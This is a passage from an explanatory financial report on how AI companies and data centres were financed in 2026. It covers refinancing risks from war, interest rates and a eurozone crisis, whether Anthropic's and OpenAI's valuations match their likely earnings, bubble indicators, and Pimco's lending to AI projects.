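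Sharma said he could be wrong if AI raised productivity so quickly that the economy outgrew its debts, interest rates fell and AI companies earned huge revenues, but he considered this magical thinking. Ted Pick forecast at the summit that AI investment would add up to 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth. US government debt is about as large as the economy, so an extra 0.7 points of growth would lower the ratio of debt to output by about 0.7 points a year. The deficit raises that ratio by more than 6 points a year, before counting any growth. Even if Pick was right, the government would still be competing with AI companies for very large amounts of money.

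### How would a wider war reach a data-centre loan?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and energy was still expensive eight months later. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, traded at $103.32 a barrel on the day of Roman's warning, according to the price table beside Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

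The war affects AI loans mainly through inflation. Fighting disrupts oil and gas supplies, which makes fuel, transport and many goods more expensive. Central banks then raise interest rates to contain inflation, and an AI company whose loan is due has to replace it at the higher rate. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, energy prices had risen since July, adding to inflation and contributing to higher interest rates.

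This process had gone furthest in Britain. The Bank of England found that UK government bond yields had risen mainly because investors expected it to set higher rates, and attributed those expectations to expensive energy and resilient growth. It had already raised its rate, and traders saw about an 80% chance of another rise in December, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网. In the United States, Brusuelas put more weight on strong domestic demand, so the war can explain only part of the rise in American rates. Peace would help AI borrowers, but probably would not bring back low interest rates.

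War could also raise electricity prices, but this would matter less to most lenders. A data centre that uses a steady 200 megawatts at $60 per megawatt-hour spends about $105 million a year on power, and a 50% price rise would add $53 million. If the owner of the $10 billion data centre had to pay all of the increase, interest cover would fall from 1.67 to 1.56, compared with 1.25 if its interest rate rose from 6% to 8%. Many data-centre leases also make the tenant, such as an AI developer, pay for power.

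A frightening event can make investors less willing to take risks, even before it affects inflation. They hold more cash, demand higher returns on risky loans and postpone new ones. A borrower whose loan falls due during this period may be unable to refinance it at a reasonable interest rate.

In 2026, however, investors stayed keen on AI despite the war. AI companies borrowed the most in June, less than four months after the war began, and the S&P 500 was still close to its peak in early November. South Korea's stock market, which two AI chipmakers dominate, grew from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 trillion by the summer of 2026. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sharma even credited AI investment with helping the world economy withstand the war.

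A war would therefore probably have to be much wider than the one in 2026 to stop AI lending through fear alone. War is more likely to do serious damage by raising inflation, but that would happen slowly and show up in interest rates first, so Roman's first two triggers overlap heavily in practice.

A wider war could also cut off some of the equity that protects lenders. State-backed investors in the Gulf, including Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, have put money into American AI developers. High oil prices make their governments richer, but if the fighting blocked exports or damaged oil and gas facilities, those governments might need the money at home.

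### What would a eurozone crisis do?

France was the eurozone's clearest weak point in November 2026. The Bank of England reported that government bond yields had risen to near their highest levels in two decades in several rich countries, and that worries about politics and public finances had contributed more to the rise in France than in Britain. The French government owes more than a year's national output, and France is due to elect a new president in April 2027.

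Doubts about a eurozone government can be self-fulfilling, because it cannot create its own currency to pay its debts. When investors demand higher yields, the government's interest bill grows, which enlarges its deficit and gives them more reason to worry. The European Central Bank (ECB) can break this cycle by buying the country's bonds. It has had a scheme for doing so since 2022, but a country must meet conditions on its public finances to qualify, and France might struggle to meet them.

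Hedge funds had already made the rise in French yields worse. A fund might buy $20 billion of French government bonds with $1 billion of its own money and $19 billion of borrowed money. If the bonds fall by 2%, the fund loses $400 million, or 40% of its own money. To return to its original ratio of bonds to its own money, it has to sell $7.6 billion of bonds, and those sales push prices down further.

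Sales like these can spread to the United States because, as the Bank noted, many hedge funds follow similar strategies in several countries. A fund that loses money in Paris may sell American bonds to raise cash. European insurers and pension funds also own American corporate bonds. If they needed money quickly, they would tend to sell bonds with ready buyers, such as those of Alphabet or Amazon. Private loans to data centres would be harder to sell, but the insurers and pension funds could refuse to renew them.

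A eurozone crisis could also hurt AI lending through banks. Eurozone banks lend dollars to American companies and projects, and they borrow some of those dollars for short periods from American investors. In 2011, during the last big eurozone debt crisis, American money market funds cut their lending to French and other eurozone banks. The banks then reduced their dollar lending more than their euro lending. A similar withdrawal could leave an American data-centre developer without a lender, even if nothing about its project had changed.

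AI companies would also lose a useful source of money in Europe. Alphabet sold a total of €15 billion of bonds in the euro market in May and November 2026. It could probably raise that amount elsewhere, but weaker companies would then face more competition for American investors' money.

A eurozone crisis could make borrowing cheaper for the safest AI companies, because frightened investors often buy US government bonds, which lowers the yields on those bonds. Whether a company's borrowing gets cheaper depends on how much its spread over the government's yield widens, as the rates below illustrate.

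| Borrower | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Strong hyperscaler | 5.8% (spread of 0.8 points) | 5.5% (spread of 1.2 points) |
| Weak data-centre company | 8.0% (spread of 3 points) | 9.3% (spread of 5 points) |

By late November 2026, France had a strained bond market but not a crisis. The Bank of England found that the trouble had barely spread to other markets, including Britain's. Of the three triggers, a eurozone crisis was the furthest from happening, and the ECB has more tools to contain one than it had in 2011.

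### How could losses in AI spread?

Central banks were at least as worried about the AI industry's own financing as about outside shocks. The Bank of England called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought it increased the risk that trouble in one market would spread to others.

Financing is circular when companies fund their own customers. For example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and both companies appear to be growing. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. If it had guaranteed the chips' value to the developer's lenders, as Broadcom did for Anthropic's, it would owe them money too. The Fed concluded in its November report that such companies could be far more exposed to a downturn than is apparent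 from their published debts, according to 樊志菁.

The Bank of England put six hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities among them. The Fed, which studied seven companies, found $3 trillion of commitments. Adding the hyperscalers' reported debt, which EconoTimes puts at more than $800 billion in mid-2026, gives about $3.8 trillion, which is consistent with the Bank's estimate.

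Most of the money is for buildings, chips and power that the companies expect to use, so the total is not an estimate of losses. They will pay much of it over many years. The concern is that AI revenue could fall short of what they expected when they made these commitments, and a 15-year lease is harder to cancel than a new building is to postpone.

Borrowing can also multiply the losses. At the ECB's annual forum in Portugal in mid-2026, Tobias Adrian, director of the capital markets department at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said he was most worried that both AI borrowers and their investors were using debt, ChannelNews reported. If a private credit fund lends $8 billion against a $10 billion data centre, it might raise $4 billion from its own investors and borrow the other $4 billion from a bank. If the owner then defaults and the data centre sells for $6 billion, the fund loses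 $2 billion, or 25% of its loan. The bank has to be repaid in full, so the fund's investors lose half of their $4 billion.

The Fed reported that hedge funds' use of borrowed money was the highest since its records began in 2013 and was concentrated in a few funds. Forced selling by just a few funds could therefore move markets sharply. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned that a reversal in AI spending could push some economies into recession.

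A stock market fall in November partly tested these fears. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, according to *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar. Some hedge funds worsened the fall by reducing their borrowing, but other markets suffered little and share prices partly recovered.

This is good evidence that the financial system can absorb a sharp fall in AI shares, but weaker evidence about AI loans, because few borrowers have to refinance in any one week. The Bank of England thought a worse shock could force investors to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares. That would push up bond yields, so a fall in AI shares could cause the rise in interest rates that Roman feared.

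Officials have described credibly how trouble could spread, but they have not forecast that it will. On 9 November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that stability would be at risk if markets overvalued AI's returns or profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The Bank was even planning to lower some capital requirements for British banks, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected a crisis soon. Investors sounded more alarmed. In a Bank of America survey that Rebecca Patterson cited on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in August, almost 40% of fund managers named hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in debt markets.

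### Which borrowers are most exposed?

Most of the largest borrowers could survive a big rise in rates. If the seven companies in the Fed's study immediately had to pay two percentage points more on all $800 billion of their debt, their interest costs would rise by about $16 billion a year. That is around 2% of the $730 billion that big technology companies were on course to spend on AI in 2026. The actual increase would be smaller at first because most of their bonds have fixed rates, and the companies could cover it by delaying a few projects.

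CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, is in a much weaker position. It owed about $50 billion in October and was still losing money, according to *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI* (Preda, 2026). A rise of two percentage points in the interest rate on all that debt would cost it $1 billion a year, and it has no profit to cover that. Its shares fell more than 15% in a day that month, and its bonds dropped to prices usually associated with financial distress. Sharma told the German broadcaster DW that this was the start of the bubble bursting, but he still considered AI companies' finances fairly solid overall.

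| Borrower | What protects its lenders | What is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Large profits from other businesses | New bonds cost more, so the companies build less |
| Oracle | An established software business | A downgrade to junk forces some funds to sell its bonds |
| CoreWeave and similar companies | Contracts with larger technology companies | Old debt falls due while they are still making losses |
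| Data-centre developers | Buildings and signed leases | Nobody will replace a construction loan |
| AI developers such as Anthropic | Fast-growing sales and support from suppliers | Investors stop providing new money |

The hyperscalers' financial strength does not fully protect weaker AI borrowers. If higher rates led Microsoft or Meta to cut its spending, its own lenders would be safer, but developers and specialist cloud companies would lose some of their best customers and could default.

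Weaker companies also depend more on private lenders, and some of those lenders were already under strain. Business development companies are American funds that lend mainly to smaller firms. According to 樊志菁, the Fed found that investors were taking more money out of these funds than they were putting in, and that the funds were limiting withdrawals. A fund in that position may not have the cash to lend even to a borrower it trusts.

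## Are AI companies valued above what they can earn?

Some AI companies are probably valued above what they can earn, and OpenAI's valuation is the hardest to justify. Anthropic's is also very high, but its sales have grown fast enough that it could earn the profit needed to justify it. The largest listed technology companies look cheaper, although the boom has inflated some of their profits. The answer to Connaughton's question of whether returns can match valuations therefore depends on the kind of company.

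### How much must a company earn to justify its price?

Suppose an investor pays $1 trillion for a company and wants a return of 12% a year. If the company pays no dividends, it must be worth $1.76 trillion after five years. If it then sells for 25 times its yearly profit, that profit must be about $70 billion.

New shares raise the requirement. If the company increases its number of shares by 3% a year, it will have 16% more after five years. The original shares will be worth $1.76 trillion only if the whole company is worth $2.04 trillion. The full calculation is:

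profit needed = price × (1 + return)^years × (1 + growth in shares)^years ÷ multiple

| Multiple of profit after five years | No new shares | 3% more shares a year | 5% more shares a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $117 billion | $136 billion | $150 billion |
| 20 | $88 billion | $102 billion | $112 billion |
| 25 | $70 billion | $82 billion | $90 billion |
| 30 | $59 billion | $68 billion | $75 billion |

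New shares reduce existing owners' stake, but a company that sells them for cash can use the money to earn more. The multiple is a bigger risk, since it depends on investors' expectations in 2031. If the company earns its $70 billion but investors pay only 15 times profit, it will be worth $1.06 trillion. The buyer will have made about 1% a year despite forecasting the profit correctly.

The longer investors wait for profits, the more a company must eventually earn to justify its current value. Howard Marks of Oaktree wrote in February that investors might need about ten years to judge whether AI infrastructure pays off, according to EconoTimes' *Howard Marks Says AI Infrastructure Payoff May Take About 10 Years* (2026). To return 12% a year for ten years, the $1 trillion company must by then be worth $3.1 trillion and earn $124 billion a year.

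### Can Anthropic and OpenAI earn enough?

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November, above its initial range of $70 to $78, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), meaning it counts shares the company has promised as well as existing ones.

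On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* put the company's market value at $1.27 trillion with the shares at $96, which implies about 13 billion shares. The fully diluted figure implies about 18 billion. Using the smaller count would value the company at $1.1 trillion at the offer price and suggest that it needed to earn $77 billion in five years, when the requirement is closer to $106 billion.

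OpenAI is still private, so its price is less certain. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, when it raised $122 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It has since sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes as a reduced target.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (IPO price) | $1.25 trillion (target) |
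| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation as a multiple of yearly revenue | 22 | 31 |
| Yearly profit needed in five years | $106 billion | $88 billion |
| Revenue growth needed, if 30% of revenue is profit | 39% a year | 49% a year |
| Revenue growth needed, if 20% of revenue is profit | 51% a year | 62% a year |

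The growth rates start from third-quarter revenue multiplied by four and assume a 12% return, a multiple of 25 and no further share issues. The row with a 30% profit margin is optimistic, because only the most profitable large technology companies have margins that high.

Anthropic has recently grown much faster than 39% a year. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If revenue doubled over the next year, it would need to grow by only 27% a year over the following four years.

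The profit margin is harder to predict. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Computing costs much less under long-term contracts. If Anthropic had paid $3 billion for the same capacity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

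Long-term contracts bring the opposite danger. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year. If sales stayed at that level, these payments would use up all the revenue and leave nothing for staff. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of the year. Many customers can therefore cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can.

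The company has time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it sold about 1.1 billion new shares in its IPO, based on Ortutay's breakdown and the final total in Anthropic (2026). Those shares are about 6% of the fully diluted count. Another sale of the same size would raise the profit its investors need in five years from $106 billion to about $112 billion.

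Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its earning power. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the note, and the borrower records the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same period, partly because of the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers.

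Shareholders also cannot assume that Anthropic will always put profit first. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors could therefore hold back a profitable product that they considered dangerous.

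OpenAI is much further from making a profit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes audited accounts that show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. It lost $10.9 billion that quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the losses as adjusted, which probably explains why a later report gives a loss of $13.5 billion.

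OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue, an estimate of yearly sales from recent business, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Starting from $50 billion, OpenAI needs to grow 43% a year instead of 49%, which is still a lot for a company whose sales have stopped rising. At the March valuation it would need a profit of $60 billion, which is less extreme.

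OpenAI replies that it has only begun to profit from the technology and that its advertising is growing quickly. In August, however, it expected advertising to bring in only $1 billion a year, about 2% of its annualised revenue. Two flat months don't prove that OpenAI has reached a limit, and a better model could revive sales. But they do show the risk a buyer takes when the price depends on several years of very fast growth.

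Investors have been unsure what these companies are worth. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 in late November, then rose 44% in about a week to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The profit Anthropic would need in five years to justify its share price rose from $94 billion to $136 billion. The company's real prospects are unlikely to have changed that much, so at least one of those prices was probably far from what the company was worth.

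### Are the big listed companies cheaper?

The five largest technology companies in the S&P 500 traded at an average of about 23 times their expected profit in October, 董静 reported for Wallstreetcn in *霍华德·马克斯：如果所有人都在谈论泡沫，那么泡沫可能还没破*. At that price, $1 trillion buys about $43 billion of expected profit in the coming year. If the multiple stays at 23, a 12% annual return requires profit to grow by 12% a year, an ordinary rate for a successful technology company, or by slightly less if the company pays dividends.

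The combined size of the largest technology companies makes their valuations harder to justify. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla are together worth $25 trillion, or 35% of the S&P 500 (Lu, 2026, *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet*). To return 12% a year, they must be worth $44 trillion in five years. At 25 times profit, they would need to earn almost $1.8 trillion a year, equal to about 6% of America's present economic output. This is not impossible, since they sell all over the world, but they could hardly reach it by taking customers from one another.

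An investor also needs to know where the profit comes from. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and in the second quarter of 2026 it raised the recorded value of that stake by about $50.5 billion, according to its quarterly filing, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The gain brought in no cash and could reverse if Anthropic's price fell. Headline profit includes such gains, though careful investors leave them out. Someone who mistook this one for regular yearly profit and valued it at 23 times earnings would add almost $1.2 trillion to Amazon's valuation.

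### What did BCA's strategists disagree about?

Four strategists at BCA Research, an investment research firm in Montreal, debated the AI boom in July 2026. 赵颖 described the debate for Wallstreetcn in *AI牛市走到十字路口！华尔街罕见上演多空大辩论*. All four accepted that AI was changing how companies work. Peter Berezin and Arthur Budaghyan argued that American shares were in an "earnings bubble", in which profits as well as prices are too high to last. Juan Correa and Noah Weisberger thought investors were underestimating what the spending on AI would earn.

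Berezin and Budaghyan first argue that if the profit margins of S&P 500 companies returned to their 2019 level, the index would trade at about 27 times expected profit, slightly above the 26.5 of March 2000, when the dot-com bubble peaked. For example, a company with sales of $50 per share and a 12% profit margin earns $6 per share, so a share price of $120 is 20 times profit. If the margin falls to 9%, the company earns $4.50 per share, and the same price is almost 27 times profit.

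The comparison holds only if margins fall back, and the pessimists have not shown that they must. Software and chip companies, which naturally keep more of their sales as profit, make up more of the index than they did in 2019. But Berezin and Budaghyan also found high prices outside the boom. Without technology and financial companies, the index traded at 26 times its past year's profit, although the remaining companies' profits had grown by only about 3% over the previous two to three years.

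Their point about cash flow is stronger. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker records the whole sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Suppose chips sell for $60 billion, cost $15 billion to make and last six years. The chipmaker reports a profit of $45 billion, and the buyer records a cost of $10 billion in the first year. Their combined profit rises by $35 billion, even though no outside customer has paid anything and the chipmaker has spent $15 billion in cash making the chips.

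The buyer then records another $10 billion of cost in each of the next five years. If the chips never earned anything, the two companies would together report a loss of $15 billion over the six years, which is what the chips cost to make. The early profit is therefore real only if customers eventually pay for what the chips do. Reported profits can look healthy while chip sales are rising, then weaken quickly when sales level off.

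Correa and Weisberger pointed to demand. The hyperscalers' backlog of cloud orders had grown by about $750 billion in two quarters. Rental prices for the newest AI chips had risen during the year, and the value of cloud contracts per megawatt of power had roughly doubled. AI had also increased Meta's advertising revenue. The hyperscalers' shares were trading at nearly their lowest multiples in ten years.

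Some of the backlog, like some of the demand for computing that Gray cited in Hong Kong, comes from AI developers that have yet to earn the money. By November, Anthropic alone had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, Rijo reported. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would lose part of its backlog and some of the value of its stake in the company. Meta's advertising gains are better evidence because the advertisers are mostly ordinary businesses paying for something they use now.

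Low multiples could mean that the shares are cheap, or that investors doubt the profits will last. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Bloomberg that heavy borrowing usually lowers multiples, so a low multiple does not prove that a price is reasonable. Shareholders in an indebted company take more risk, so they pay less for each dollar of profit.

Judging by the debate, the optimists explained demand in 2026 better, while the pessimists were better on how reliable the profits were. The two sides disagreed less about how the boom would end. Correa and Weisberger also expected the spending to end, probably disruptively, but they worried more about falling valuation multiples than about a collapse in profits.

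### Which tests show a bubble?

Prices look very different depending on which profits an investor compares them with.

| Test | Reading in 2026 | Reading in the dot-com boom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price against expected profit, five largest technology shares | About 23 | About 65 | Relies on forecasts |
| Price against expected profit at 2019 margins, S&P 500 | About 27 | About 26.5 | Assumes that margins will fall |
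| Price against ten years of past profit, S&P 500 | About 41 | 44, the record | Understates lasting growth |
| Shares needed to make up 21% of the S&P 500 | 3 | Nearly 10 | Measures dependence, not price |

The ten-year measure, known as CAPE, divides share prices by average profit over the past decade, adjusted for inflation. Shares can look expensive on this measure but reasonably priced relative to expected profit. A $138 share trades at 23 times profit if investors expect earnings of $6 a share. If the company earned an average of $3.37 a share over the past ten years, the same share trades at 41 times that average. Both ratios are correct, and the disagreement is about whether earnings will stay near $6.

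Analysts' profit forecasts have usually been too high. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, calculated that analysts since 1985 had predicted profit growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, but the companies achieved about 7% (Lichtenberg, 2026, "Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999"). A company with an annual profit of $100 billion would earn $184 billion after five years at the predicted rate but $140 billion at the actual one. If investors had paid a price that would return 12% a year on the forecast, they would earn only about 6% a year, even if the shares ended the period at the multiple of profit they had assumed.

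That would disappoint investors but would not be a crash. The figures are averages over four decades, mostly without bubbles, so optimistic forecasts alone are not evidence of a bubble. Lamont's more specific concern was that forecasts had jumped. After strong recent profits, investors are tempted to expect the same growth for years, and shares look cheap against those expectations just when the expectations are least reliable.

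The table suggests that the largest technology companies were far less overpriced than in 2000, while the broader market was expensive. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for a bubble is strongest for such companies, but most of these tests don't work for them because they have no steady profit to compare with their prices.

### Does a bubble need oblivious investors?

Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said on 20 October that the AI boom was "almost certainly" a bubble. *三位华尔街大佬激辩AI泡沫*, from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2026), reports that he compared it to the dot-com boom, when many fanciful businesses failed but a few companies such as Amazon came to dominate their markets for decades. He also said that American companies had mixed success getting value from AI models and were re-examining their bills from Anthropic and OpenAI.

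Marks, whose view is often contrasted with his, had spoken two days earlier and was not replying to him. Marks thought a true bubble involved irrational exuberance, recklessness and investors who were oblivious to risk. Investors in October feared missing further gains, but they were also constantly asking whether AI was a bubble, so he did not think they were oblivious. He added that investors who kept asking this would probably show some restraint even if it was a bubble.

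The test is a poor way to rule out a bubble. Plenty of people were discussing one in 2000, and technology shares still crashed. Marks himself warned investors about internet shares around the peak that year. The economist Robert Shiller published *Irrational Exuberance*, a book arguing that American shares were far too expensive, in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked.

People buy shares even when they know there is a bubble. Suppose a share is worth $60 based on its likely profits but trades at $100. An investor who sees a 70% chance of it reaching $130 within a year and a 30% chance of it falling to $60 expects it to be worth $109 on average. Buying makes sense even though the investor thinks the share is badly overpriced. Fund managers also risk losing clients if they miss a boom. Jim Paulsen, a veteran investor, said that giving up technology shares seemed almost foolish when they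 always did better than the rest.

Some investors also showed signs of the obliviousness that Marks thought was missing. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, said the boom had attracted investors who had no idea what they were buying and behaved as if they were in a casino. On 2 November Marks said the recent fall had partly dispelled the belief that AI shares would never go down, Sina Finance reported. If so, at least some investors still held that belief when he gave his October interview.

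His point about restraint has more support. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion some people had expected. But investors paid more than the initial price range, then bid the shares up by a quarter within two weeks, during a very public argument about a bubble. Worry can slow a rise in prices without bringing them in line with future earnings, so the profit calculation is a better guide than investor sentiment.

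### How could AI succeed and its investors still lose?

Railways are the best-known example of a technology that transformed an economy but ruined many of its investors. In 1885 railway shares accounted for more than 80% of active trading on the New York Stock Exchange, according to Lu, a senior adviser at the private equity firm KKR. After the Panic of 1893, a third of America's railways went bankrupt and more than 500 banks failed. But the trains kept running, and by 1900 the railways carried nearly twice as much freight as in 1890 and charged over a fifth less to move a ton one mile.

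In the early 1880s, investors built the West Shore railroad from the New York area to Buffalo, close to the New York Central's existing route. The two companies cut their rates to win traffic from each other, which helped customers at investors' expense. The West Shore went bankrupt in 1884, and the New York Central took it over the following year. Freight trains still use part of the line.

Borrowing made such competition far more dangerous. Suppose a railway costs $100 million, of which $70 million comes from bonds at 6% and $30 million from shareholders. It expects a profit of $9 million a year before interest and owes $4.2 million a year in interest. Then a rival builds a parallel line, freight rates fall, and profit before interest drops to $3 million. The railway can't pay its interest, so a court hands it to the bondholders. If buyers want a 6% return, the line is worth $50 million.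 The bondholders have lost $20 million and the shareholders have lost all $30 million, while farmers and factories get cheaper transport.

Berezin made a similar argument at the BCA debate, saying that electricity made businesses more efficient but not necessarily more profitable, because their competitors had it too. AI developers face the same danger if several companies offer models of similar quality and compete on price. This happened a little in 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, although heavier use still raised the total by more than $5 billion.

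AI investors have less time to wait for customers than railway investors had, because chips age much faster than track. But the hyperscalers have other businesses to support them through a price war, which few railways had.

Picking the eventual winner is not enough protection either. Shares in Amazon, Griffin's example of a company that survived the dot-com crash, fell more than 90% between late 1999 and 2001. Someone who bought at the peak waited about ten years to break even. An investor who wanted 12% a year would have needed the shares to triple over those ten years.

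## What did the speakers' own firms stand to gain?

Connaughton had more to lose from his warning than anyone else at the summit, because Bain Capital was then trying to sell a large stake in a data-centre company. Roman's position was mixed, because Pimco still owned billions of dollars of AI debt but had already sold about half of its two largest holdings. It could also earn more on new loans if other lenders became nervous. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs and Jon Gray of Blackstone mostly made points that suited their firms, while Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley made some that did not suit his.

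### How did Pimco become a large lender to AI?

In July 2025 Morgan Stanley told four large asset managers that they were finalists to finance a Meta data centre in Louisiana and would have to pair up to win. Pimco and its partner beat Apollo and KKR, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Pimco Outmaneuvered Apollo, KKR to Win $29 Billion Meta Deal* (2025). The financing included $27 billion of debt, and Pimco held about $18 billion of it when the bonds were priced that October.

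Within days the bonds rose from 100 cents on the dollar to more than 110. The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025) reported that Pimco had a paper profit of roughly $2 billion and had already sold more than $1 billion of the debt. Such a fast rise suggests that Meta paid a higher interest rate than it needed to. Pimco could charge more because few lenders can supply $18 billion at once.

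Pimco's next big deal was a data-centre campus in Michigan for Oracle. The project cost $16.3 billion, of which shareholders provided about 15% and bonds the rest, according to GMT8 Press' *Pacific Investment Management Company intends to sell a portion of the assets* (2026). By July 2026 Pimco's funds held about $10 billion of those bonds. Between 30 and 40 people oversaw the firm's AI infrastructure investments, and Dan Ivascyn, its chief investment officer, personally approved every deal, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in July.

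Roman told Bloomberg TV earlier in 2026 that Pimco had found the Meta debt "incredibly attractive" and had used its size to get a good investment. Ivascyn, by contrast, said he did not want to hold more than the normal share of AI investments, because nobody could be sure how companies would make money from AI. Pimco was therefore already making large AI loans while expressing caution in public months before the summit.

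These loans are large for the borrowers but small for Pimco. Its holdings of $18 billion and $10 billion make up about 1.2% of the $2.3 trillion it manages. If both sets of bonds had lost a tenth of their value, Pimco's clients would have lost $2.8 billion, or 0.12% of their money.

### Why might a lender benefit from nervous markets?

Rising yields reduce the value of the bonds a lender already owns but increase what it can earn on new loans. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of 20-year AI bonds that pay 6.5% and has another $30 billion to lend. If nervous investors push the yield to 7.5%, the old bonds lose about 10% of their value, or $1 billion. The new loans earn an extra $300 million a year, so the fund makes up the loss in a little over three years. If it had sold half of the old bonds beforehand, it would need less than two years.

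Nervous markets also let a lender demand stricter terms. In Louisiana, Pimco obtained a promise that Meta would reimburse investors for some losses if it left the data centre early or did not renew its lease and the site was then worth less than an agreed amount. If a tenant left a building with a $10 billion loan and the building sold for $7 billion, a full guarantee of this kind would cover the lender's $3 billion loss.

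In Michigan the parties argued mainly about how long the debt would last. Bank of America, which arranged the financing, and the developer Related first wanted shorter-term debt, which costs less. Pimco insisted on long-term bonds that matched Oracle's lease, so that nobody would have to find a new lender before the lease ended. The borrower also wanted the right to repay early, which can hurt a lender. If a lender has lent $1 billion at 7% and rates fall to 5%, the borrower will refinance, and the lender will earn $20 million a year less on the same money. Pimco accepted early repayment only in a form that protected its return.

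A lender needs such protection because it does not share in a borrower's success. Pimco explained this in a 2026 article on AI spending, using a model by the economist Robert Merton. In the model, shareholders own whatever is left after a company repays its debt, so they gain from risk that lenders would rather avoid.

Suppose a company owes $100 million and can choose between two projects. The safe one will be worth $110 million. The risky one has an equal chance of being worth $180 million or $60 million, an average of $120 million.

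| | Safe project | Risky project, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | $100 million | $80 million |
| Shareholders receive | $10 million | $40 million |
| Total | $110 million | $120 million |

The risky project is worth more in total, but lenders lose $20 million and shareholders gain $30 million. Pimco argued that a company makes a similar choice when it borrows to build AI infrastructure. Roman's warning fits this view, which reasonably describes a bondholder's position and is also convenient for a firm negotiating better terms.

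### Did Pimco act on its own warning?

Pimco reduced its AI holdings before Roman spoke. GMT8 Press reported in April that Pimco was looking to sell some of its Oracle debt. By October it had sold about half of each of its Meta and Oracle positions while prices were high, according to 杨. The Oracle bonds later fell from an issue price of 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88. If Pimco sold half of its $10 billion in Oracle bonds near the issue price, its clients avoided a loss of roughly $535 million. Pimco had also bought both sets of bonds at a clear discount to the official price, which gave it further protection against losses.

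Pimco turned down several new deals, including the Broadcom financing for Anthropic that Blackstone had helped to arrange, an $11 billion sale of junk bonds by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and a loan for an Oracle-linked data centre in New Mexico. But it remained one of the largest holders of the Meta and Oracle debt, and bought into the SpaceX financing.

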